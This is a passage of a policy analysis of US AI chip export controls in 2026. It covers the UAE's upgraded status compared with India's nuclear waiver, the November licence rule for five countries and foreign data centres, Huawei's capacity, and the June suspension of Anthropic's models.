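The UAE's help in the war against Iran, which the United States calls Operation Epic Fury, was a prominent official reason for the upgrade. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) release *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) presents the upgrade as recognition of that help and of the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, which it received in September 2024 and which only India shared at the time. In the rule itself, BIS also cited the UAE's trade with the United States, its investments there and its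 export control system, which BIS considered a leader in the region. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE.

The UAE belongs to none of the four main supplier regimes, so membership could not have been a reason for placing it in A:5. BIS's table marks every other country in A:5, including India, under at least three of the four regimes.

Emirati officials had lobbied for chips for years and had studied India's case. After the war began, they went directly to the White House and cited India as a Major Defense Partner that had gained better trade terms, according to the *Wall Street Journal*'s account in The Jerusalem Post. This is unusually clear evidence that one country can use another's exemption to argue for its own. It also fits the prediction that exempting countries by name invites bargaining, although Abu Dhabi wanted the chips so badly that it would surely have bargained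 without India's example.

### The UAE's status beside India's waiver

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2008 exemption for India and BIS's exemption for the UAE both reward a strategic partner that had stayed outside the usual arrangements, but they work quite differently.

| | India's nuclear waiver, 2008 | The UAE's chip exemption, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | All members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, by consensus | The United States alone, without public consultation |
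| What the beneficiary promised | Inspection of civilian sites, an Additional Protocol, a moratorium on tests and restraint in exports | Matching investment in American AI infrastructure and action against diversion |
| Permitted users | Inspected civilian facilities only | Listed companies and the government, including the armed forces |
| Who checks | Inspectors from the IAEA | American officials, helped by exporters' records |
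| Can others qualify? | No other country | No other country, but companies in the UAE may apply |
| How it can end | By consensus for the group, or by each supplier for its own sales | By American decision at any time, and in April 2027 for G42 and Core42 unless BIS renews their approval |

In 2008, dissenting members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group could at least delay India's exemption and obtain a public statement from India. No government had a comparable opportunity in July 2026, because the American procedure did not require other governments to agree. If Saudi Arabia or Israel wanted something in return for the UAE's promotion, it had to ask afterwards.

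India's promises were also easier for outsiders to judge, because IAEA inspectors could find out whether imported fuel had left a listed site. Outsiders have no equivalent way to judge the UAE's commitment against diversion. American officials can count chips in a data centre, but Eastland and King report a second worry, that China could use the chips over the internet, which a count would not reveal.

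The two cases differ most in their treatment of the military. The nuclear suppliers tried to keep their goods out of India's weapons complex. BIS approved the Emirati defence ministry to receive chips without a licence but required the country's private universities to apply for one. BIS wanted to keep the technology away from China and strengthen an ally in the Gulf, rather than restrict it to civilian use.

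The UAE's status is less secure than India's waiver, which has no expiry date and which the suppliers could withdraw only by consensus. BIS can change the UAE's status by publishing another rule. That suits Washington if it wants the UAE to keep behaving well, but a cautious Emirati planner might want a second source of chips in case a future administration takes a different view of the war, the investments or G42.

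Lawyers disagree on whether the arrangement will spread to other countries. Morgan Lewis expect it to become the template for other Gulf or strategic partners. Squire Patton Boggs think the model may recur but find no indication in the rule that BIS intends to use it elsewhere. A government seeking the same status would know roughly what impressed Washington, but it has not been told how much investment is enough or whether it could qualify without helping in a war.

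### Silence in the region and anger in Congress

The UAE welcomed the decision. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba* (2026), its ambassador in Washington said the decision affirmed decades of "deep and dependable" cooperation. The government's promotional site, UAE Perspectives, presented the status as reflecting the country's record as a trusted custodian of sensitive technology.

There is no known official reaction from Israel or Saudi Arabia. The Jerusalem Post's report and NEWSru.co.il's *США расширили ОАЭ доступ к передовым технологиям* (2026) describe the rule without quoting any Israeli official, and the main press accounts quote nobody from the governments of Qatar, India or China.

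Israel had less reason to complain about chips than the headlines suggested. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) reported that no other Middle Eastern state, including Israel, had the UAE's new status. Breaking Defense reported that Israel already had it, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has long listed Israel in the less favoured A:6 group. However, BIS was not enforcing the chip licence requirement on A:6 countries, so in July 2026 an ordinary Israeli company, unlike an ordinary Emirati one, could buy an advanced chip without a licence. Indian companies did not need a licence either. The UAE's advantage over Israel was mainly in satellites, military components and other goods under the wider exception.

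Saudi Arabia and Qatar fell behind the UAE. In November 2025 Humain and G42 received identical allowances. Eight months later G42 could buy as many chips as it liked, while Humain still needed a licence for each purchase beyond its allowance. Research on nuclear supply suggests that a state will be alarmed when a neighbour and competitor gets better terms, but the Saudi government seems to have made no public protest. It may not have felt threatened, since the UAE is a rival for investment and influence more than a military enemy. It may also have preferred to ask for the same terms privately, since it still depended on Washington for its next licence. Either explanation could account for the silence, so the episode does not show whether the pattern from nuclear supply holds for chips.

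The loudest objections came from Congress and concerned China and corruption. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the rule "corrupt" and asked Kessler and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to testify. MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company connected to the Trump family. Warren said the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial. A CNBC story, *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), found no evidence in the rule that these dealings had influenced it. The White House denied any conflict of interest.

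Two House Democrats, Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, wrote to Lutnick with more specific questions. They doubted that companies such as G42 had adequate safeguards against diversion to China, according to *Kamlager-Dove, Meeks Demand Answers*, published by Kamlager-Dove's office. Kamlager-Dove and Meeks (2026) asked what changes in Emirati conduct had persuaded the department that the risk was gone, and requested the text of any agreements with the UAE on export controls. They set a deadline of 2 September.

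These critics wanted the United States to be more careful with the UAE, but they did not argue that it had been unfair to Saudi Arabia, Qatar or any other state. In 2008 Ireland and New Zealand could raise the interests of states outside the bargain, if only weakly, but no institution with a say in the 2026 decision had a reason to do so.

### What Washington received

The case for the rule is that it ties the Gulf to American technology. Michael Horowitz, a former senior Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that the aim was undoubtedly to stop China from becoming the UAE's preferred vendor of AI technology, but that it remained to be seen whether this would work. Andrew Feldman, the head of the chipmaker Cerebras, which hoped to sell chips to G42, called it good policy to keep supporters of American values "within our technology ecosystem".

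The Gulf's record partly supports this. G42 had cut its Chinese ties to obtain American chips. Its chief global affairs officer, Talal Al Kaissi, said after the rule that the company would "double down" on safeguards because it regarded them as a competitive advantage. A firm built on American hardware would lose a great deal by letting it leak. By contrast, when the United States refused to sell the UAE drones, the UAE turned to China.

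China had drones to sell, but Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argued after the 2025 agreements that only the United States could supply high-end chips to the Gulf at scale, because American controls on chipmaking tools limited the number and quality of Chinese ones. It recommended using that advantage to extract concessions. If Lawfare was right, the UAE had no other source for the chips it wanted most, and Washington could have asked for more. The timing also suggests that Chinese competition was not the main reason the conditions loosened. The war, the investments and the president's liking for deals explain it better.

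In *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) thought it unclear what the United States had got in return. The official announcement supports their doubt. BIS reported that the UAE had "reaffirmed" its investment commitments, including the matching investments it had promised in May 2025, so Washington was accepting a promise it already had. The UAE did help against Iran, but it had done so before the rule was issued, so the rule looks more like a reward for past help than an exchange for new commitments.

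The investment figures are also unclear. In the rule, BIS valued Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. Semafor described a sum of that size as a pledge. UAE Perspectives claims that existing investments have passed $1 trillion and that a further $1.4 trillion "investment and technology framework" is under way. None of the three sources gives a schedule for checking whether the matching investments have been made.

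Security experts doubted the bargain for other reasons. Chris McGuire, who served in both the Trump and Biden administrations, warned that the UAE would become "a backdoor for China" and that sales there would worsen the shortage of chips in the United States. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative research group, argued that being a great partner against Iran did not show that the UAE could keep a data centre secure. This was the weakest part of the official reasoning, which treated loyalty in war as evidence of good export controls. Physical safety is another problem, since attacks during the war hit several data centres in the Gulf.

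BIS is responsible for enforcing the conditions. In 2025 CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls* described the agency as understaffed, underfunded and poorly equipped. It lost staff and $20 million of its budget that year. At the July 2026 hearing Kessler called the enforcement unit overburdened and defended a request for another $215 million. The approval list makes enforcement easier by letting the agency concentrate on a dozen or so large buyers, but officials no longer review each big order before the chips ship.

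Washington's main remaining leverage is the deadline of 6 April 2027. Until then it can still ask G42 for specific concessions, such as American ownership, outside inspection of its data centres or a published set of security rules. If BIS extends the approval without asking for any, it will have given up the best opportunity the rule left it to learn what the UAE would agree to.

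## November 2026: five countries are singled out for licences

On 19 November 2026, four months after promoting the UAE, BIS began requiring sellers to get a licence before sending the most advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. None of the five was under an American arms embargo or on any of BIS's lists of countries of concern, and BIS had never enforced a chip licence requirement against ordinary buyers there. The same rule restricts data centres anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

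BIS issued the measure as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency invites comments. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) notes that agencies often reserve this type of rule for emergencies.

### The Megaspeed affair

The rule came out within days of a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that buys Nvidia chips and rents out their computing power. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports an allegation that Megaspeed passed more than $7.5 billion worth of chips to Chinese firms through its subsidiaries in the region. The company denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspections. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned shortly before the rule appeared, after reports about personal ties to a businesswoman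 who had worked at Megaspeed.

Governments in the region were already investigating. Earlier in the year, after a request from the FBI, Indonesian officials raided Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary and found server racks without processors, which suggested that nobody had ever installed the chips there. On 13 November Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking with customs whether imported chips had since left the country, and whether they had done so legally. Singapore was also investigating, and its home affairs ministry complained that the United States had given it only limited help.

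The affair probably explains the rule's timing better than it explains its content. The law firm Wiley called the rule "long-awaited" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), and Morrison Foerster write that companies had generally expected some of the changes. *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules* (Stan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had repeatedly held back from listing Singapore and relented only after the department was criticised. The Bureau of Industry and Security's official announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Agencies rarely disclaim their own rules this way. Together with the Semafor report, the wording suggests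 that much of the pressure came from outside the Commerce Department.

### The licence requirement for five countries

The requirement applies to chips in the top control category. It covers exports to the five countries, re-exports from elsewhere and transfers between companies inside each country. The Bureau of Industry and Security cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", but its summary of the rule sets no threshold for that risk. The secretary of commerce can add more countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. The summary does not describe any process for removing a country from the list.

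The licence requirement does not apply to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided that the seller reports the shipments. An American cloud company can therefore continue to equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence.

BIS's threat to downgrade countries that tolerate evasion extends beyond the five, so a favoured country such as Poland could in principle lose its position too. Companies involved in evasion could face temporary export bans or be added to the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of foreign buyers.

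The rule also affects countries that want to make their own chips. BIS presumes that an advanced processor from a foreign factory is a controlled AI chip unless someone can show otherwise. Designers in places that need licences for AI chips now have fewer ways to overcome this presumption, and BIS's wording appears to include the five countries among those places. The licence requirement gives a Malaysian start-up a reason to seek a processor outside American control, but the rule may make that harder if the start-up hires a Taiwanese factory to make one.

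### The worldwide control on data centres

Before November, American controls covered selling a chip but not renting out its computing power. BIS had taken that position in a 2009 opinion and confirmed it in 2014, according to Wiley's alert. A Chinese company that could not import H100s could therefore rent them in Malaysia.

Under the new control, a seller needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies from Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means a total TPP above 12 million, or about 760 H100s. For the newer GB300, the limit is 200 chips.

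That is very little for training. At 40 per cent of their top 16-bit speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the January 2025 rule would have begun to restrict model weights. Chinese companies can still rent enough computing power abroad to run or adapt smaller models.

According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds together the TPP of "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance their workloads as one system, to try to stop operators from avoiding the limit by splitting up their sites. For example, an operator might have two sites in Malaysia and rent 500 H100s at each to the same Chinese company. The chips at each site have a combined TPP of 7.9 million, which is below the limit. If the sites are linked, the total is 15.8 million, and the operator needs a licence.

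The control also covers a change of use after delivery. An operator that bought its chips for local customers needs a licence before it starts renting more than the limit to Chinese customers. The rule still applies to chips built into a foreign-made server. Operators that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they risk losing future supplies. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media use to choose what to show their users, because it does not see the same security threat in them.

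BIS will judge applications case by case. This is odd, because it normally refuses to let a Chinese company own advanced chips in Malaysia but will consider letting it rent them there. Morrison Foerster call some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals "contestable". A data centre owner in the region who relied on the 2009 opinion might reasonably feel that the United States changed the rules after the investment.

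### Who needs a licence in December 2026

The rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including its licence requirement for every destination. Before the repeal, Poland and Switzerland could buy chips freely only because BIS had promised not to enforce the Diffusion Rule.

Morrison Foerster explains that, for most other countries, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went back to the older licence requirement for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. As BIS had been enforcing it, the requirement did not apply to countries that were also in the favoured groups A:5 or A:6. BIS's country lists name 47 destinations in the D groups. Israel and Taiwan are exempt because they are in A:6, which leaves about 45. The five new countries bring the total to about 50, and most buyers in the UAE need a licence as well.

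The example in the table is a locally owned company that wants to buy 5,000 H100s. The order is above the small-order limit of January 2025 but well below the national cap. The company has no Chinese parent and does not plan to rent computing power to Chinese customers. Every country in the table is also in group B.

| Country | Other groups, December 2026 | January 2025 rule | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
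| Japan | A:1 to A:5 | No licence if the buyer certified its use | No licence |
| Poland | A:1 to A:5 | Licence, with approval presumed | No licence |
| Switzerland | A:1 to A:5 | Licence, with approval presumed | No licence |
| India | A:1 to A:3, A:5 | Licence, with approval presumed | No licence |
| Israel | A:6, D:2 to D:4 | Licence, with approval presumed | No licence |
| Singapore | A:6 | Licence, with approval presumed | Licence |
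| Brazil | A:2, A:4 | Licence, with approval presumed | Licence |
| Malaysia | None | Licence, with approval presumed | Licence |
| UAE | A:5 | Licence, with approval presumed | Under the July 2026 rule, no licence for approved companies and a licence for others |
| Saudi Arabia | D:3, D:4 | Licence, with approval presumed | Licence |
| Pakistan | D:2 to D:4 | Licence, with approval presumed | Licence |

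The January 2025 rule would have treated ten of these countries alike. By December 2026 their treatment differed, and the country groups explain only some of the differences. Israel and Singapore are both in A:6. Israel is also on three lists of concern and Singapore is on none, yet only the Singaporean company needs a licence. Brazil was also singled out, although it belongs to the nuclear and missile regimes. Twice in 2026, BIS overrode its own lists by naming specific countries, first to improve the UAE's position and then to worsen that of the five.

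AI chip controls now treat India and Pakistan differently, as nuclear trade rules have since 2008. Pakistan needs licences because it is on the missile list, and the November rule did not single it out.

### How the governments responded

Singapore was the first to respond, and its response was mostly about its reputation. On 17 November the trade and digital development ministries said they were studying the measure and talking to affected companies and American officials. According to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026), they described Singapore as a trusted business hub that does not condone companies using it to break other countries' laws, including export controls. They also said they were exploring how to arrange "trusted access" for Singaporean companies.

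The digital minister, Josephine Teo, used the same phrase at an event in the United States and had already spoken to the deputy secretary of state, Christopher Landau. According to Stan, Teo pointed out that about 6,000 American firms have a base in Singapore, and declined to discuss the complaint about limited American help. AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to keep in touch about investigations involving Megaspeed and the American server maker Supermicro. CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026) reports that by 18 November they had also agreed to follow up on arrangements for continued access.

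Prime Minister Lawrence Wong of Singapore came closest to objecting on principle. On 24 November he offered to help the United States check how companies were using their chips, but said that Singapore was not there to enforce other countries' export controls. AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026) adds that Wong still expected businesses in Singapore to comply with those controls. Three days later the deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said the government had not confirmed whether Nvidia had stopped shipping servers to the country.

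Thailand was more accommodating. Its vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the government was prepared for the rule and did not want the country to become a hub for sending American goods on to China. Thai officials would look more closely at the companies involved, especially data centres. Indonesia said only that it was reviewing the rule and asking its industry about the effect on operations and investment. Malaysia's customs checks began before the rule came out, so they are evidence of concern about diversion or American suspicion, not of a response to the list.

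Ang's account of the regional reaction covers the four South-East Asian states but quotes nobody from Brazil. *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026), by China's state news agency Xinhua, reports Singapore's statement without any comment from Beijing. A short news report is weak evidence that Beijing is indifferent, especially as the data-centre control is aimed mainly at Chinese companies.

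None of the South-East Asian governments publicly described the rule as a threat to its security, or complained as Poland had in January 2025. Poland could present itself as a loyal ally that Washington had overlooked, while Singapore had to answer a suspicion about smuggling, and public anger would not have helped it do so. The threat of a downgrade gave all five countries a further reason for tact, so their politeness is weak evidence of whether they think the list is fair.

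### A response to smuggling or a penalty on weaker states

The rule can reasonably be seen as a measured response to diversion. Three of the five governments were already looking for missing or re-exported chips, and Thailand openly shared the worry. A licence requirement also allows sales to continue after a check. BIS restricted only chips and left Singapore in A:6. It could have moved all five countries into the D groups, where they would have lost licence exceptions for many other goods.

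The choice of countries is harder to defend. The Megaspeed allegations concern South-East Asia, so they do not explain why BIS included Brazil. BIS also gave the UAE's government and two of the country's largest AI companies unlimited access, even though security experts had warned in July that the UAE could become a route for chips to China. Since January BIS has even been willing to consider allowing sales of H200s to China itself. The risk of diversion clearly matters to Washington, but investment, help in a war and good relations with the president's advisers can evidently outweigh it.

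A critic could add that the five had little means of retaliating. China, by contrast, has answered American controls by restricting exports of minerals that American factories need. Malaysia packages and tests many of the world's chips, but interrupting that work would hurt Malaysia first. Singapore was put on the list even though it had signed the Pax Silica declaration. Thailand and Brazil are both designated major non-NATO allies of the United States.

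Weakness alone does not explain why BIS chose these five, however, since it spared dozens of equally weak countries. The accusation would be better supported if BIS had also spared a stronger state with a similar record of diversion. The UAE comes closest, although most of its private companies need licences too. Lutnick's reported delays also complicate the accusation, because they suggest that Singapore's good relations with Washington protected it until a scandal made further delay politically damaging.

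Diversion explains the action in South-East Asia more convincingly than politics does, but politics better explains the date. The lack of published criteria is a separate fault, and it matters more for legitimacy. Without criteria, Malaysia cannot tell how far it must tighten customs checks, prosecute smugglers and report shipments to get off the list, and the Philippines, which is not on the list, cannot tell how much smuggling would get it added.

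### The exclusion for American companies

If a Malaysian company and an American one build data centres on neighbouring plots, the American company can have its chips as soon as Nvidia can deliver them, though it must report to BIS. The Malaysian company has to wait for a licence that it may not get. A customer who needs computing power soon therefore has a reason to choose the American company, even if the Malaysian one has a perfect record.

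BIS has a practical reason for treating American and local companies differently. It can fine an American parent company, demand its records and prosecute its managers more easily than it can a foreign owner. But BIS evidently does not assume that American operators will turn Chinese customers away, because the worldwide limit on serving them also applies to American data centres abroad. If that limit works, it already deals with much of the rental problem, so the extra licence for local companies has to be justified by the risk that chips will be physically diverted.

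The exclusion also covers companies from allied countries. A Japanese-owned data centre in Malaysia needs a licence, just as a Malaysian-owned one does. Under the January 2025 rule, a Japanese company could have applied for a single approval to build in most of the world, on much the same terms as an American one. The November rule is therefore less generous to Japan than the rule it replaced, at least for business in the five countries.

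Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, warns that the rule could end South-East Asia's data-centre boom. The exclusion makes a change of ownership more likely than a collapse, since American companies can keep building. Even they were cautious at first; Serene Nah, Asia-Pacific head of the American operator Digital Realty, stressed the day after the announcement that it was "still an interim rule".

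Host governments would keep the construction work, the electricity demand and some of the tax revenue, but they would have less say over who uses the machines. Local owners may conclude that the quickest way to get chips is to sell control to an American parent. G42 is reportedly planning to become an American company for much the same reason. A government that wanted AI to strengthen its own firms has reason to resent this, even if the country's total computing power keeps growing.

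Singapore's position now looks similar to the UAE's. In both countries most local companies need a licence, while major American ones do not. The main difference is that the UAE also obtained exemptions for its government and two local companies. Singapore has requested trusted access for its own companies, which may lead to similar exemptions. On 1 December Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised Singapore's cooperation and said that "trustworthy entities" would continue to get American technology, AsiaOne reported. Helberg's department does not issue the licences, but the phrase fits a system of approved end users. If BIS does approve Singaporean companies by name, Malaysia and Thailand will have a precedent to cite, as the UAE did with India.

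## 2022 to 2026: rival chips, domestic programmes and diversion

Nvidia had halted chip shipments to South-East Asia by 26 November 2026, a week after the new licence rule took effect, according to The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026). The rule allowed licensed sales and exempted American-owned data centres, so the company seems to have cut supply further than the law required. This gave governments in the region a stronger reason to consider non-American suppliers.

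Third states could buy Chinese chips, fund their own, or make do with rented computing power and models that anyone can download. Smuggling, mostly for buyers in China, is another response to the controls. Many of these efforts began before November 2026, and some before the first controls of October 2022, so their dates and stated reasons matter as much as the sums spent.

### How many chips Huawei can make

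Huawei is the main alternative to the American suppliers. It announced its Ascend line of AI processors in 2018, four years before the chip controls. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates how Huawei's output compares with Nvidia's.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of the 2026 chips, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |
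| Speed of a leading chip with 4-bit numbers, in trillions of operations per second | 2,000 (Ascend 950) | 13,500 (B300) |
| Rough price of that chip | $20,000 | $40,000 |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power. The main limit on its production is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 750,000 of its 2026 chips with slower memory, and about 430,000 with foreign memory it had already stockpiled or smuggled in. Chinese high-bandwidth memory would be enough for only about 240,000 more, and newly smuggled memory for another 80,000. In 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that China's top memory maker could supply enough memory for 250,000 to 300,000 of a different Huawei Ascend chip in 2026, The Decoder reported.

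A buyer who wants to run existing models loses less by choosing Huawei than one who wants to train new ones. At the prices Epoch AI gives, Nvidia's B300 does about 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar as the best version of Huawei's Ascend 950. But the two chips can move the same amount of data to and from memory per dollar, which often limits how fast a model runs. Nvidia's better software probably makes the real gap wider.

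Foreign buyers also have to compete with Chinese buyers. The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market* puts Huawei's expected AI chip revenue at $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025.

### Offers to Egypt and Malaysia

By August 2026 Huawei had spent more than a year trying to sell Ascend chips to data centres in the Gulf and South-East Asia, without a confirmed sale, according to Pixel Magazine's *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington* (2026). It then bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government. According to Adeli's *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* (2026), the bid offered 1,408 Ascend 950s for training models and 600 more chips for running them, all within twelve months. On Epoch AI's figures, the order would provide at most about as much computing power as 1,000 H100s.

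Egypt is on the American missile list and needs a licence for advanced chips, yet Huawei's offer of about 2,000 slower ones was enough to make Washington hurry to compete. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) reported that the State Department was assembling a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. President Xi Jinping of China visited Cairo in September and agreed with his Egyptian counterpart to expand cooperation on AI, but *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) reported that the big technology deal went to the American side. It is unclear whether the Americans relaxed any of their security conditions. India's Homi Bhabha had played suppliers off against each other in much the same way in 1955.

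*Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Malaysian government was leaning towards Huawei's Ascend 910C for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million), but had signed nothing. A deal would make it the first foreign government to openly choose Chinese AI chips over American ones. The Trump administration had warned in 2025 that using the 910C anywhere could break American export rules.

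American chip controls are not the obvious explanation for Malaysia's interest in Huawei chips, because in September a Malaysian buyer could still get Nvidia chips without a licence. The licence requirement came in November, too late to be a motive. *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) gives the project's purpose as greater control over national data. *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026) cites a person familiar with the government's discussions as saying that it regarded the choice as purely commercial, though a government worried about American retaliation would say that in any case. Malaysia may also have wanted a second supplier in reserve, since it had already faced a cap on its chip imports in January 2025 and an American request to monitor every Nvidia shipment.

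Huawei was also looking for customers abroad. In June 2026, five months before Brazilian buyers needed American licences, the head of its cloud business in Latin America said it was considering deploying Ascend chips there (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*).

Huawei's production limits need not prevent small sales. The Egyptian order was just over 0.1 per cent of Huawei's expected output for 2026. If Malaysia spent its whole budget on 910Cs at $20,000 each, the price Epoch AI assumes for a newer model, it would get about 25,000, or 6 per cent of the 910Cs Huawei could make in 2026.

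The European Union could not switch suppliers so easily. It plans four or five "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 processors each. If those were B300s, replacing them would take 2.7 to 3.4 million Ascend 950s, around twice the total number of AI chips Huawei expects to make in 2026. For the next few years, Chinese chips are a realistic alternative for a small government project, but not for computing on the scale the EU plans.

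### National chips and computing centres

Many governments are funding their own chip factories, AI processors or public computing centres. The table lists some of the larger programmes and how American chip rules treated each buyer when its programme began.

| Programme | Announced | Money | American chip rules at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, chip industry | December 2021 | 760 billion rupees (about $10 billion) | No AI chip controls yet |
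| EU, Chips Act | February 2022 | €43 billion, public and private | No AI chip controls yet |
| South Korea, AI chips | June 2022 | 1.02 trillion won over five years | No AI chip controls yet |
| India, IndiaAI Mission | March 2024 | 104 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) | No licence needed |
| Brazil, national AI plan | July 2024 | 23 billion reais over four years | No licence needed |
| Britain, public computing | January 2025 | £2 billion by 2030 | First tier |
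| EU, InvestAI | February 2025 | €200 billion target, public and private | Ten members in the first tier, 17 in the second |

The chip-industry programmes came first. India wanted factories and jobs, and the EU had just been through the shortage of 2020 and 2021, when its carmakers ran out of chips. South Korea has two of the world's largest memory makers and hoped to sell processors as well, though it also kept buying American ones. In October 2025 Nvidia announced it would supply about 260,000 processors to the South Korean government and several of the country's largest companies.

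InvestAI looks more like a reaction, since the European Commission launched it four weeks after protesting against the three-tier rule. But Europe would still need American licences, because InvestAI's gigafactories would use imported processors. Xinhua reported that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke in November 2026 of seven of them, at a cost of about €30 billion.

*Sovereign by necessity?*, a study by Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) of the University of Surrey, cites an index of national AI programmes in which Japan and the UAE account for more than two-thirds of the investment that governments have disclosed. The January 2025 rule put Japan in the first tier, and the UAE had been negotiating special terms since 2025. This suggests that exclusion is not driving the spending, because if it were, the excluded states should be spending the most. About 70 per cent of the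 projects in the index have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

Most of these programmes therefore give governments control over where the machines are located and whose law applies to the data, but leave them dependent on American chips. One supercomputer set up in India in 2026 uses American chips and Emirati financing. This spreads India's risk among partners, but Washington could still refuse to sell it the next generation of chips.

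Since 2026, governments have been more explicit about whether they can rely on the United States. Early that June, the EU launched a "tech sovereignty" initiative to reduce its dependence on foreign technology, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The law firm Bristows notes that the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act the same month. The EU had begun to act days before the US government gave it a much stronger reason to reduce that dependence.

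### Eighteen days in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Three days later the US Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic alone, ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using the models without a licence, inside or outside the United States. The order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

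According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter did not specify the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It replied that the demonstration it had seen revealed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

Compliance Week reported that the controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos, and approved American organisations were the first to regain access. Foreign customers regained access to Fable on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

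Close allies had lost access along with everyone else. Digital Watch cites reports that these included Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States, and that the British government institute that tests advanced models was also cut off. Britain and the EU lobbied for exemptions, according to *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (Chandler, 2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed overreliance on certain models and told reporters, "It is never a good idea to have one option." Fortune (2026) described the order as the first effective use of a "kill switch" that Europeans had long feared.

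Woodward and Rogoyski infer that dependence on American AI has gone from a theoretical risk to a demonstrated one. Within days, a government can withdraw a model that customers use over the internet, and customers usually have no remedy under their contracts. In June the United States did so without published criteria and, at first, without exceptions for allies. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS service in a crisis, and that was enough to make Europe build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance.

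They do not expect most countries to copy Galileo, however, because the cost of training a leading model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. Almost no state outside the United States and China could keep up. They recommend cheaper protection:

- data centres at home that can run open or licensed models for government and critical services, for tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars;
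- open models adapted to national languages, for less than $10 million each;
- contracts with at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, plus a downloadable model in reserve;
- agreements with producing states on advance consultation and on continued access for allies.

This is a programme for hedging, since a country that followed it would go on using American models while they were available.

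Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that they are generalising from a single case, which may prove an aberration, but argue that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* raises the possibility that Washington wanted to block Fable for Americans as well and used export controls because they were available. If so, the episode reveals little about how the United States ranks its partners, though it still shows how quickly Washington can cut them off.

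The lesson also applies less directly to chips, because chips already delivered keep working after a supplier cuts off a buyer, whereas an online model stops the same evening. A government frightened by the events of June 2026 might therefore want more chips on its own soil, which for most buyers still means buying more from Nvidia.

### Rented machines and downloadable models

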